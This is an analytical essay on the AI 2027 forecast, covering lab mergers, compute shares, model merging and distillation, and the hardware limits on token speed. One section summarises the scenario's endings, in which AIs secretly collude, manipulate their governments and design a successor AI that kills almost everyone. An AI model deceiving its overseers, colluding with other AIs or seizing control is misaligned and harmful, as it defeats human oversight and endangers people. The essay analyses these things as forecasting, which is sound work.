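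Total thinking also rises only modestly, from 15 million human-equivalents for Agent-4's copies in September 2027 to 30 million for Safer-3's in February 2028 (400,000 × 75) and almost 40 million for Safer-4's in April. The merger alone would account for nearly all of that increase if OpenBrain kept using the same share of its chips to run AI researchers.

### Five times the compute, a third more pace

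After the merger, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent. Their AIs are similarly capable in December 2027, but by February OpenBrain has slowly pulled ahead, which AI 2027 attributes to its advantage in compute. Yet OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, so OpenBrain is only a third faster.

If compute explained the whole difference, the pace of research would rise with roughly the 0.18 power of compute, because 5^0.18 is about 1.33. The 2.5-fold gain in compute from the merger would then speed up OpenBrain's research by only about 18%, less than the 26% implied by Yudkowsky's illustrative figures from 2008.

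But the two projects differ in other ways. American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent's progress by 40% in February, and AI 2027 doesn't specify whether DeepCent's multiplier of 150 includes that damage. If it doesn't, DeepCent's effective multiplier is 90 and OpenBrain is 2.2 times as fast, ignoring the smaller losses from Chinese attacks. Pace would then rise with about the square root of compute, and the merger would increase it by nearly 60%. If the 150 does include the damage, DeepCent would reach 250 without the attacks, and OpenBrain's extra chips would seem to give it no benefit, which can hardly be the intended result. OpenBrain's advantage is also only about three months old by February, and OpenBrain insists on safer designs while DeepCent adopts a quick fix that reduces performance only a little.

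The definition of the multiplier probably matters more. It compares a company's pace with that of the same company working without AI, so it leaves out the faster progress that a project with five times the chips would make with human researchers alone. On this reading, OpenBrain's real lead in pace is larger than 200 to 150, but the story doesn't specify how much larger.

This would also resolve an apparent contradiction. According to AI 2027, research at this stage is heavily limited by compute for experiments, so a fivefold advantage in chips ought to matter a great deal, yet the multipliers are close together. Both can be true if the multipliers mainly measure how well each AI uses its chips. AI 2027 says that a multiplier above about 25 requires an AI with better judgement than the best human researchers about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The figures for August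 2027 also fit this reading. OpenBrain then has only twice DeepCent's compute, but the multipliers are 25 and 10, further apart in proportion than they are after the merger. DeepCent's models are two months behind at that point, whereas the two sides are level in December.

Even a lead of a third could be decisive at these speeds. With multipliers of 200 and 150, OpenBrain gains the equivalent of 50 months of human-paced algorithmic progress on its rival every calendar month, for as long as further progress is possible. The best case for the merger's importance within the story is that a modest compute advantage matters much more once AI research is already moving very fast, although that speed has to come from something other than the advantage itself.

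### Consensus-1

The final merger joins the American and Chinese AIs to enforce a treaty. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's AI secretly offers Safer-4 a deal in July 2028. The two agree to divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4 and its American partners, and to design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding aim is to uphold the agreement. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries then gradually replace their old chips at the same rate, and the Chinese side believes it is carrying out an ordinary peace treaty.

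Neither side has to trust the other or find every hidden data centre. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. AI 2027 admits that designing an AI to uphold a treaty is impossible today, and assumes that it becomes easy once someone has worked out how to give a superintelligence chosen goals. The arrangement also avoids Yudkowsky's objection that AIs with different designs can hardly exchange thoughts, because the rivals build a common successor instead of joining their minds.

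In the race ending, the same deal comes in 2029. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart have each persuaded their governments to build up huge arsenals, and they present Consensus-1 as a way to make peace. Consensus-1 actually serves the two AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Consensus-1 can't explain the fast thinking in either ending, because Agent-5's subjective century is over by mid-2028 and Safer-4 is already superintelligent when the negotiations begin. The merger also wouldn't add much compute. At the 2027 shares, adding DeepCent's 10% to the merged OpenBrain's 50% would increase OpenBrain's compute by a fifth. The slowdown ending closes some time after 2030 with AIs that think thousands of times faster than people, but it gives no calculation for that figure. By then, robot factories have been expanding for years and settlers are spreading through the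 solar system.

### How the forecast has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the 65% figure to about 75% based on newer data.

Results varied widely around this average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. But in the story, models score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the middle of 2025. The best real model scored 74.5%, barely above the starting score of 72%. Compute grew mostly on schedule, though Lifland and Kokotajlo think the largest training run had not clearly grown since February 2025.

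AI sped up software research less than the scenario predicted, and the scenario's whole acceleration depends on that speed-up. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, says its starting estimate was too high because it published before a study by the evaluation group METR found that AI tools were slowing programmers down. Its estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had first assumed for the start of that year. The group suggested that the low grade for this prediction was arguably too harsh, since the starting point was wrong and AI's usefulness had still grown a good deal during the year.

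Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the forecast pace, the takeoff, which fills 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff. Without that adjustment, 75% of the forecast pace gives roughly August 2027 to late 2028. More recent evidence may have reversed the delay. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the story, if a later METR estimate is right.

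These grades bear on the assumption that one company leads clearly enough for a government to give it everyone else's chips, but they don't test the mergers, which come later in the story. The scenario's publishers have moved away from assuming such a clear leader. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and tells a new story in which OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind at the start of 2027.

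Dean's projections for the original scenario give the leading company 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, Google's AGI effort 16%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%. The leader would then be the largest of several similar projects, and these three rivals together would have nearly twice its compute.

A narrow lead could still become a wide one during a fast takeoff. When the multiplier is 4, as in March 2027, a company one month behind is four months behind in human-paced algorithmic progress. When it is 50, a company one month behind is more than four years behind. But the runner-up reaches the same point a month later, unless the leader can use that month to stop it. A government choosing between nearly equal companies would also have less reason to back OpenBrain, and companies that still hoped to win would have less reason to hand over their chips for token payments.

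## What the rivals would add: their chips, models and know-how

The world's stock of chips limits how many a merger could add. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If delivery and installation take three months, about 16 million were running by then. Dean had forecast 18 million for that date, so hardware supply has roughly kept pace with the AI 2027 scenario.

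### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, and Google and Meta give their own laboratories only part of what they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts the compute each laboratory uses. The first column below gives its central estimates for December 2025, and the other columns are calculated from them by division.

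| Laboratory | H100 equivalents in use | Share of the 16 million running | Compute after absorbing the other four | Compute after absorbing the whole world's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 3.5 times | 9 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 3.9 times | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 5.1 times | 13 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 6.2 times | 16 times |
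| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4% | 10 times | 26 times |

The last column gives an upper bound. A project that uses a share s of the world's compute can multiply its supply by at most 1/s, because it would then have all of it. A share of 10% allows a factor of 10, compared with 5 for OpenBrain's 20%. The estimates are rough. OpenAI's figure could be anywhere from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, and if chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running and OpenAI's upper bound drops to 7.

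The "other four" column is more relevant because the scenarios mostly describe mergers between laboratories. OpenAI would have 3.5 times its present compute. SpaceXAI would have ten times, but only because it starts so far behind. Whichever laboratory absorbed the others, the merged project would have the same 6.1 million chips, or 38% of those running worldwide. The remaining chips serve smaller AI developers, cloud customers, image and video models, and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. A government could seize those too, but it would have to shut down whatever was running on them.

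China would add little compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. According to a later count in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records, about 10% of all compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The *AI 2027* scenario projected that China would have 12% in mid-2026.

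### How much growth a merger replaces

The faster compute grows anyway, the less the 2.5-fold gain from AI 2027's planned merger matters. An older Epoch AI estimate has the world's total compute growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that rate, the merger's gain equals about nine months of growth.

That growth figure is now out of date. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The older figure covers all existing chips and the newer one covers only additions, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth over a year at a similar 2.6-fold for compute capacity and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents.

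| Growth measure | Growth per year | 2.5-fold merger equals | OpenAI absorbing four rivals equals | OpenAI absorbing the world's chips equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total since 2022 | 3.3 times | 9 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| New capacity since 2024 | 2.5 times | 12 months | 16 months | 29 months |
| OpenAI's own compute, 2023–2025 | 4 times | 8 months | 11 months | 19 months |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 times | 7 months | 10 months | 17 months |

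A merger like the one in AI 2027 is therefore worth between seven months and a year of ordinary growth. Even if OpenAI took every AI chip on Earth, it would gain at most about two and a half years of such growth.

Seizing rivals' chips could be much faster than building new data centres, though, and months matter in a race. A large American data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), and the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took 13. A merger also takes chips away from competitors, which building does not.

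However, part of the gain is growth that would otherwise have come later. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it, which they can't do for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples, so they hold about 80% within five years. A merger takes the remaining share at once, and afterwards the project can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

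### What happens if the merged project stops serving customers

A merged project could get a much larger increase in thinking by using more of its chips to run automated researchers. Suppose a merger multiplied OpenBrain's compute by 2.5 and the company then raised the share that runs these researchers from Dean's 6% to 60%. They would have 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as much compute, and the 15 million human-equivalents of September 2027 would become 375 million. Alternatively, the company could keep 300,000 copies and make each one faster. By Steinhardt's rule for trading copies against speed, each would run about 8.5 times faster, at more than 400 times human speed, if the hardware allowed it.

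Raising the researchers' share of OpenBrain's compute from 6% to 60% would take 54 percentage points from other uses. In Dean's breakdown for the last quarter of 2027, customers use only 13%, so cutting them off would raise the researchers' share to 19%. To reach 60%, the company would also have to stop nearly all its training runs, which use 20%, and its generation of training data, which uses 22%. That would leave almost no compute to train any better model the researchers designed.

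The jump in compute for automated researchers is easier to achieve with real companies' figures than with those of the fictional OpenBrain. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI. If a company with that split already used 6% of its compute for automated researchers, shutting down its products could raise that share to 56% without taking chips from experiments or training. If a merger also multiplied the company's total compute by 2.5, the researchers would have 23 times as much as before.

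A single company could make most of this jump without a merger by shutting down its products tomorrow. But its customers would then go to a competitor, which could spend their money on chips. A project that had absorbed its competitors wouldn't have this problem, which is probably the best argument that consolidation itself makes a burst of thinking more likely.

Someone would still have to pay for the compute. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, and the company was probably charging more than twice what it cost to answer a prompt. By the third quarter it was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute, according to Epoch AI. Without customers, that money would have to come from somewhere else. A national government could provide it, but private investors probably wouldn't for long.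 Other suppliers couldn't easily take over the customers either, because demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year while capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

The other drawback is that researchers have less compute for experiments per hour of thought. If experiments keep the same share of a compute supply that has grown 2.5-fold while thinking grows 25-fold, each hour of thought has a tenth as much experimental compute. This is why Dean kept the share at 6%.

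Output also depends on how much text each copy has to process. Epoch AI modelled the output of the world's 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of all AI compute, running a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second on requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million on requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common when AI agents do long tasks. The lower figure, 2.5 times the output of OpenBrain's workforce in September 2027, is the better guide because automated research would involve a lot of long requests. The 40-fold difference between the two figures is also larger than the whole gain in the reallocation example.

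### Why a rival's chips are not ready to use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that H100 equivalents compare chips by the peak rate of 8-bit calculations on their specification sheets. Google's seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip it designs for itself, counts as 2.3 H100s. Chips with the same rating may not be interchangeable, because how fast a chip runs a particular model also depends on its memory, its connections to other chips and the software.

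About three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other large owners rely mainly on Nvidia. Engineers write the most heavily used parts of a model's code for one family of chips and must rewrite and retest them for another. Rounding also differs slightly between chips, which can disrupt a long training run.

Differences in memory size cause trouble even within one family of chips. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes when stored at four bits per parameter. By his memory figures, a single instance needs at least 56 H100s, or seven of the largest Nvidia chips he expected in 2027. Two recent Nvidia racks read their memory equally fast, but one holds 13.4 terabytes and the other 20.7. After loading the model, the larger rack has nearly twice as much room for the working memory of separate copies. A merged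 project would have to match its work to its chips, perhaps training on the newest machines and running smaller experiments on the rest.

Anthropic's experience suggests that these problems are manageable. It runs its models on Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In spring 2026 it also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for itself, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic was using in December 2025. So a laboratory can use a direct competitor's chips by renting them.

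Contracts may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term agreements. Outside investors own parts of some data centres, and other data centres serve as security for loans. The forced sale in AI 2027 would be hard to carry out in reality, because OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any chips to sell. A real order would have to bind Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google, and Google both rents compute to Anthropic and competes with it.

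### Can two models become one?

A rival's model is a file, so it is much easier to move than its data centre. The merged project could quickly copy the best model onto all its chips. If the project already had the best model before the merger, the rivals' models would be useful only if it found a way to combine the models.

The most direct method is weight averaging, in which engineers take two models of identical design and average each pair of corresponding weights (parameters). Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues tested this on image recognition in *Model soups* (2022). They fine-tuned copies of one trained model, giving each a short extra round of training with different settings, and then averaged the versions that worked well together. Their largest averaged model correctly labelled 90.94% of the images in a standard test, just above the previous record of 90.88%. It was the same size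 as each of the models averaged to make it, so it ran at the same speed.

This works because the averaged models were all fine-tuned from the same original. Researchers often picture a model's possible settings as a landscape in which height represents error. Fine-tuning moves a model only a short way, so the versions stay in the same valley, and a point halfway between two of them usually has low error too. Two models trained from different random starting points end up in different valleys with a ridge halfway between them, so averaging them may produce a model that does no better than guessing.

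Part of the reason is that the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. In one network, the first unit might respond to cats and the second to dogs, while in another the order is reversed. Both networks work equally well, but averaging them gives two units that each respond weakly to both animals. A layer with 512 units has more than 10^1,000 possible orders, so two separately trained networks will almost never match by chance.

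In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa tried to undo the shuffling. Their method reorders one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, then averages the two networks. On a small image-recognition task, they could blend the weights of two separately trained networks in any proportion without increasing the error, but only after making the networks 32 times wider than normal. In narrower networks, blending still increased the error. The method also assumes the two models have the same layers in the same sizes. Competing laboratories choose different numbers of layers, widths and token vocabularies, so most weights in one model have no counterpart in the other.

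Recent work on merging language models has therefore kept to models with a common ancestor. Yunshui Li and colleagues at ByteDance, in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), averaged successive snapshots from a single training run. This raised a 100-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test from 54.3 to 61.6. Cohere built its 2025 model Command A partly by training specialist models in fields such as code and mathematics from one base model and merging their weights. A company can get these useful gains by merging its own models, without acquiring a rival's.

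#### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation avoids the problem of mismatched weights. A "student" model trains on answers from a "teacher" model, so the two can have completely different designs. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published the best-known recent results with its R1 model in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions produced with R1, to train smaller models from other companies. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error, without a teacher, the model solved only 47%.

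These results count against Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that AIs with different designs could hardly share what they had learned, since they can share a good deal through text, though something may still be lost. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a teacher model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Transferring the preference this way therefore depends on a shared internal code, as Yudkowsky thought, but models without one can still learn skills from each other that show up in the text itself.

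A merger would make distillation easier by giving the student model unlimited access to the teacher model, including reasoning that companies hide from customers. But competitors already do some distillation without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A student model also rarely surpasses its teacher at the teacher's strongest tasks, so if the leading models are about equally good, pooling them would mostly improve each one where it is weak.

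None of these methods makes a model of a given size produce tokens faster. Distillation can transfer a large model's skills to a smaller, faster one. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model still solved 55.5% of the competition problems. But a company can distill its own best model without a rival's help, and Dean already assumes that OpenBrain does so throughout 2027.

### What the rivals know

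Know-how may matter more than the chips. Anthropic used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet in November 2026 the two companies' newest models were together at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending on compute had been growing faster in the meantime, however. Meta had about a million H100 equivalents and offered enormous pay packages to other companies' researchers, but Epoch AI still described it in May 2026 as trying to catch up.

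The lag between laboratories gives a rough idea of how much their secrets would add. The record on the same index has changed hands 12 times since March 2023, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data. That is about once every four months, so a laboratory that absorbed the current leader would typically jump ahead by a few months. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, according to an earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In cybersecurity, models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by six to seven months.

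If outsiders need about seven months to match a leader, each leader's private knowledge is worth at most about seven months of progress, and less if the outsiders are also short of chips. A project that absorbed four equal rivals would then gain up to 28 months if their secrets didn't overlap and could all be combined, and nothing if all five had discovered the same things. The gain is probably nearer the low end, because the laboratories work on the same problems, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. A few months to a year seems a reasonable guess.

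If compute accounts for half of AI progress, as in AI 2027, then the merger's extra chips, equal to about a year of chip growth, would add around six months of overall progress. The rivals' know-how could easily add as much, and it would spread quickly through the merged project as long as the people who have it agree to stay.

### Mergers and state pressure in 2026

In the largest recent merger involving a leading laboratory, xAI was acquired in early 2026 by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, rather than by a rival laboratory. The combined business soon began renting out its data centres to customers including Anthropic and Google, so its chips had more users than before, even though ownership had become more concentrated.

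The American government came closer to the methods of AI 2027. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of the company's model. Otherwise, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon would either cut ties and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt the model to military needs. In AI 2027, the president uses the same law to merge the American laboratories. Congress passed it in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War, and some experts told the Associated Press that using it as Hegseth threatened would be unprecedented.

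In March the Pentagon chose to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could force other government contractors to stop using Claude (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The threatened use of the Defense Production Act would have drawn Anthropic's model further into government service, while the label pushed the company out of it. Neither would have given Anthropic's chips or models to a competitor.

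By July the White House was deciding which companies could have access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). This gives the state considerable control over the two laboratories, but they remain separate and still compete.

A full takeover, which Porcaro (2026) considers in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, would be expensive. The US Constitution lets the government take almost any private property, including company shares, but requires "just compensation". In the simplest case the government would buy all the shares at their market price. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public later in the year. Porcaro suspects that the government could pay much less than that, but even at a steep discount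 it would pay far more than the nominal sums in AI 2027. The government would then own Anthropic's models outright. Most of the chips would still belong to Amazon, Google and other companies that rent them out, and the researchers could resign.

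## How fast a single model can be made to run

Steinhardt's rule for trading copies for speed implies that a merged project could run each of its automated researchers at more than 400 times human speed if it gave them most of its compute. AI 2027's conversion between human speed and tokens puts that at over 5,000 tokens a second. In August 2026, OpenAI began offering one of its leading models at up to 750 tokens a second. More chips would do little to close the gap, because a single line of thought can use only a limited number at once.

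### What happens during one token

A chip keeps almost all of a model's weights in memory separate from its processors. For every token, it has to fetch the weights and multiply by them, one layer after another. It also fetches the stored context, a set of numbers saved for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. On most chips the fetching takes longer than the multiplying, so memory bandwidth limits how fast the model runs.

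*Inference Arithmetic* works through a model whose weights take up 69.3 gigabytes. It serves 64 users, whose stored context adds 16.1 gigabytes, and the memory delivers 6.7 terabytes (6,700 gigabytes) a second:

(69.3 + 16.1) GB ÷ 6.7 TB/s = 12.75 milliseconds per token

Each user therefore gets about 78 tokens a second. Serving one user instead of 64 would raise that user's speed only to about 96 tokens a second, because the chips would still have to read all the weights. The same hardware reads a 1,024-token prompt in 37 milliseconds because it can take in the whole prompt at once, but it needs 13 seconds to write 1,024 tokens.

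Chips can read a model's weights once to serve many users, so providers process requests in batches. *token economics* (2026) describes a rack of chips that runs a batch of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens every 20 milliseconds. The rack produces about 128,000 tokens a second, but no single user gets more than about 50 of them.

An owner who wants one copy to run faster can spread the model over more chips, so that each reads a smaller part of the weights. But each chip then has only part of the result for each layer, and the chips must exchange these parts and add them up before starting the next layer. This gives a simple lower bound:

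time per token ≥ (bytes read ÷ total memory bandwidth) + (layers × exchanges per layer × delay per exchange)

Adding chips shrinks the first term. It does nothing for the second, and usually makes it larger.

### Trading copies for speed

Dean's example of 1,000 future chips uses only the first term. The model's weights take up 5 terabytes, and each chip reads its memory at 720 terabytes a second. The table shows where his two speeds come from.

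| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per instance of the model | 1 | 10 |
| Copies sharing each instance | 440 | 10 |
| Data read at each step | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Data read per token produced | 36 GB | 530 GB |
| Time per step | 22 milliseconds | 0.74 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens per second | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

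The second arrangement is 30 times faster than the first but has one-fifteenth of the throughput, because only ten copies share each reading of the weights, compared with 440 in the first (fourth row).

Running copies faster sacrifices less total throughput when tasks are longer. Dean assumes that each copy keeps 20,000 tokens of context. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. At that length, each copy's stored context grows from 25 to 120 gigabytes, so a chip has room for only about 90 copies. The first arrangement then runs about 90,000 copies. The fast copies slow down only from 1,350 to about 1,160 tokens a second. Choosing speed now reduces throughput by a factor of 3.5, which is probably closer to the real tradeoff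 for automated research.

Dean's figure of 1,350 tokens per second also assumes that ten chips can exchange results instantly. His model has 250 layers, and splitting a model across chips takes at least two exchanges per layer in common designs, or at least 500 per token. If each exchange takes a microsecond (a millionth of a second), 500 of them add half a millisecond to the 0.74 milliseconds each token would otherwise take.

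The time an exchange takes depends on the hardware and software. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the chips Nvidia gained through a deal with the start-up Groq pass a message from one chip to the next in 0.35 microseconds, according to Nvidia's specification. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a paper from Epoch AI, starts from about 1 microsecond per hop on ordinary Nvidia chips. It then refines this with the delay estimates built into Nvidia's communication software: 6.8 microseconds for any exchange within a server, plus 1.2 for each chip after the first. The total for ten chips is 17.6 microseconds.

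| Delay per exchange | Basis | Tokens per second, each copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Dean's assumption | 1,350 |
| 0.35 microseconds | Nvidia's specification for one hop between Groq chips | 1,100 |
| 1 microsecond | Erdil's first estimate for one hop | 800 |
| 5 microseconds | Illustration | 310 |
| 17.6 microseconds | Nvidia's communication software, ten chips in one server | 105 |

The second row is optimistic, because an exchange among ten chips usually takes more than one hop. The last row is pessimistic for a chip designed for this one job, because much of the 17.6 microseconds is overhead from general-purpose software. A range of 300 to 1,100 tokens a second seems fair for Dean's hardware. The top of that range is below his figure, and the bottom is less than half of the 667 that Agent-4 needs in the AI 2027 story.

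### Why ten times the chips does not give ten times the speed

Steinhardt's rule implies that eight times as many chips can make a model four times faster, over and over again. Erdil asks why, in that case, nobody serves models at enormous speeds. His answer is that the delay grows with the number of chips. Engineers cut each table of weights into a grid of pieces, so in a group of N chips each exchange involves about √N of them. If those chips pass results around a ring, with a delay of t per hop, the time per token is

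layers × exchanges per layer × 2t × (√N − 1) + bytes read ÷ (N × bandwidth of one chip)

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the first grows. The model therefore runs fastest at a certain number of chips, and adding more slows it down, however much the owner is willing to spend.

GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters at two bytes each. Erdil counts four exchanges per layer at a microsecond per hop. On his formula, five H100s would run the model at 46 tokens a second and 50 would run it at 148, so ten times the chips give about three times the speed. With 500 chips, the speed drops to 60 tokens a second. In practice, engineers would connect that many chips as a branching tree, which has shorter routes than a ring, so the speed would drop less.

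GPT-3 would run fastest on 42 chips. Erdil estimates that an 8-billion-parameter model can reach at most 966 tokens a second, using 11 H100s, and a 70-billion-parameter model at most 234, using 26. GPT-4 would reach 56 tokens a second on 173 H100s, if outside reports of its design are right. Real services come reasonably close to these limits. In 2024 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the fastest Nvidia-based providers at about 400 tokens a second for the 8-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

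OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for about 10,000 groups of 173. If it absorbed every rival, it could run several times as many groups, each at the same speed as before. After a merger, the owner can also give each copy more chips, which can raise the serial speed of the whole workforce. But a merger can't raise the top speed of any copy, because a single laboratory already has far more chips than one copy can use.

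Better chips do raise the top speed. For a large model on its best number of chips, Erdil's formula simplifies to

shortest time per token ≈ 3 × (layers × exchanges per layer × t)^(2/3) × (bytes read ÷ bandwidth of one chip)^(1/3)

Increasing memory bandwidth tenfold makes such a model only 2.2 times faster, while cutting the delay per hop to a tenth makes it 4.6 times faster. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, because bigger models also tend to have more layers. Google's 2022 results closely matched this. The best times for models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, so a model 68 times larger took eight times as long per token.

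Erdil's full model also accounts for reading stored context, sparse designs and the time needed to move the data itself. This transfer time explains much of why faster service costs more. With 100 requests per chip, sending their results adds about 16 microseconds to every exchange on an H100 server. A fast service therefore has to process requests in small groups, which spreads the hardware cost over fewer requests.

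Prices show the same pattern. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster, according to Xie and colleagues, and by May 2026 it ran only about 1.75 times faster. Under Steinhardt's rule, a 2.5-fold speed-up would reduce throughput by a factor of only 1.6. Part of the difference between that factor and the sixfold price is profit, since Xie and colleagues believe the fast mode was Anthropic's highest-margin product. OpenAI charges three times its standard price for the fastest mode of GPT-6.2 Astra and will charge six times from March 2027, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026).

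All these figures assume that the chips stand close together, ideally in one rack. Between cities, each exchange would take milliseconds.

### Moving the weights next to the processors

The fastest machines of 2026 keep the weights in SRAM, a type of memory built into the processor, instead of in ordinary memory chips. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The American company Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut up into dozens of chips. The processor holds 44 gigabytes and reads them at 21,000 terabytes a second, about 6,000 times the rate of an H100.

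Large models need many wafers, but Cerebras (2026) avoids most of the exchanges between them by dividing each model by layer. The first wafer holds the first few layers, the second holds the next few, and so on. Results leave a wafer only when it has finished all its layers. The drawback is that only one wafer works on a given token at a time, while the others work on tokens for other users.

Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model would need 114 of these wafers for its weights alone. Reading all the weights takes 0.24 milliseconds per token, which by itself would allow about 4,200 tokens a second. The bottleneck is now the arithmetic. Each token takes about 20 trillion operations, two per parameter, and Xie and colleagues estimate that a wafer actually performs about 15.6 × 10^15 a second, an eighth of the advertised figure. The arithmetic therefore takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, which limits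 the model to fewer than 800 tokens a second. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) reports that a hand-off between wafers can take as little as 2 microseconds in Cerebras's newer CS-4 system, so the 113 hand-offs would add at least 0.23 milliseconds per token.

The main weakness of this approach is its small memory. A current Nvidia chip package carries 288 gigabytes, more than six times as much as a whole Cerebras wafer. The longest context that Cerebras supported on its public service in May 2026 was 128,000 tokens, and almost half of the agent requests that Xie and colleagues collected were longer than that. SRAM has also nearly stopped shrinking. Cerebras's second wafer held 40 gigabytes, and its third, made with a more advanced manufacturing process, holds only 44.

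Nvidia's Groq chips follow the same principle on a smaller scale. Each holds about 500 megabytes, and 256 of them fill a rack. The start-up Taalas goes further and builds the weights into the circuits, so its chip doesn't have to load them. The drawback is that each chip can only ever run one model, apart from small adjustments (Nexithon Technologies, *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet*, 2026). AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas.

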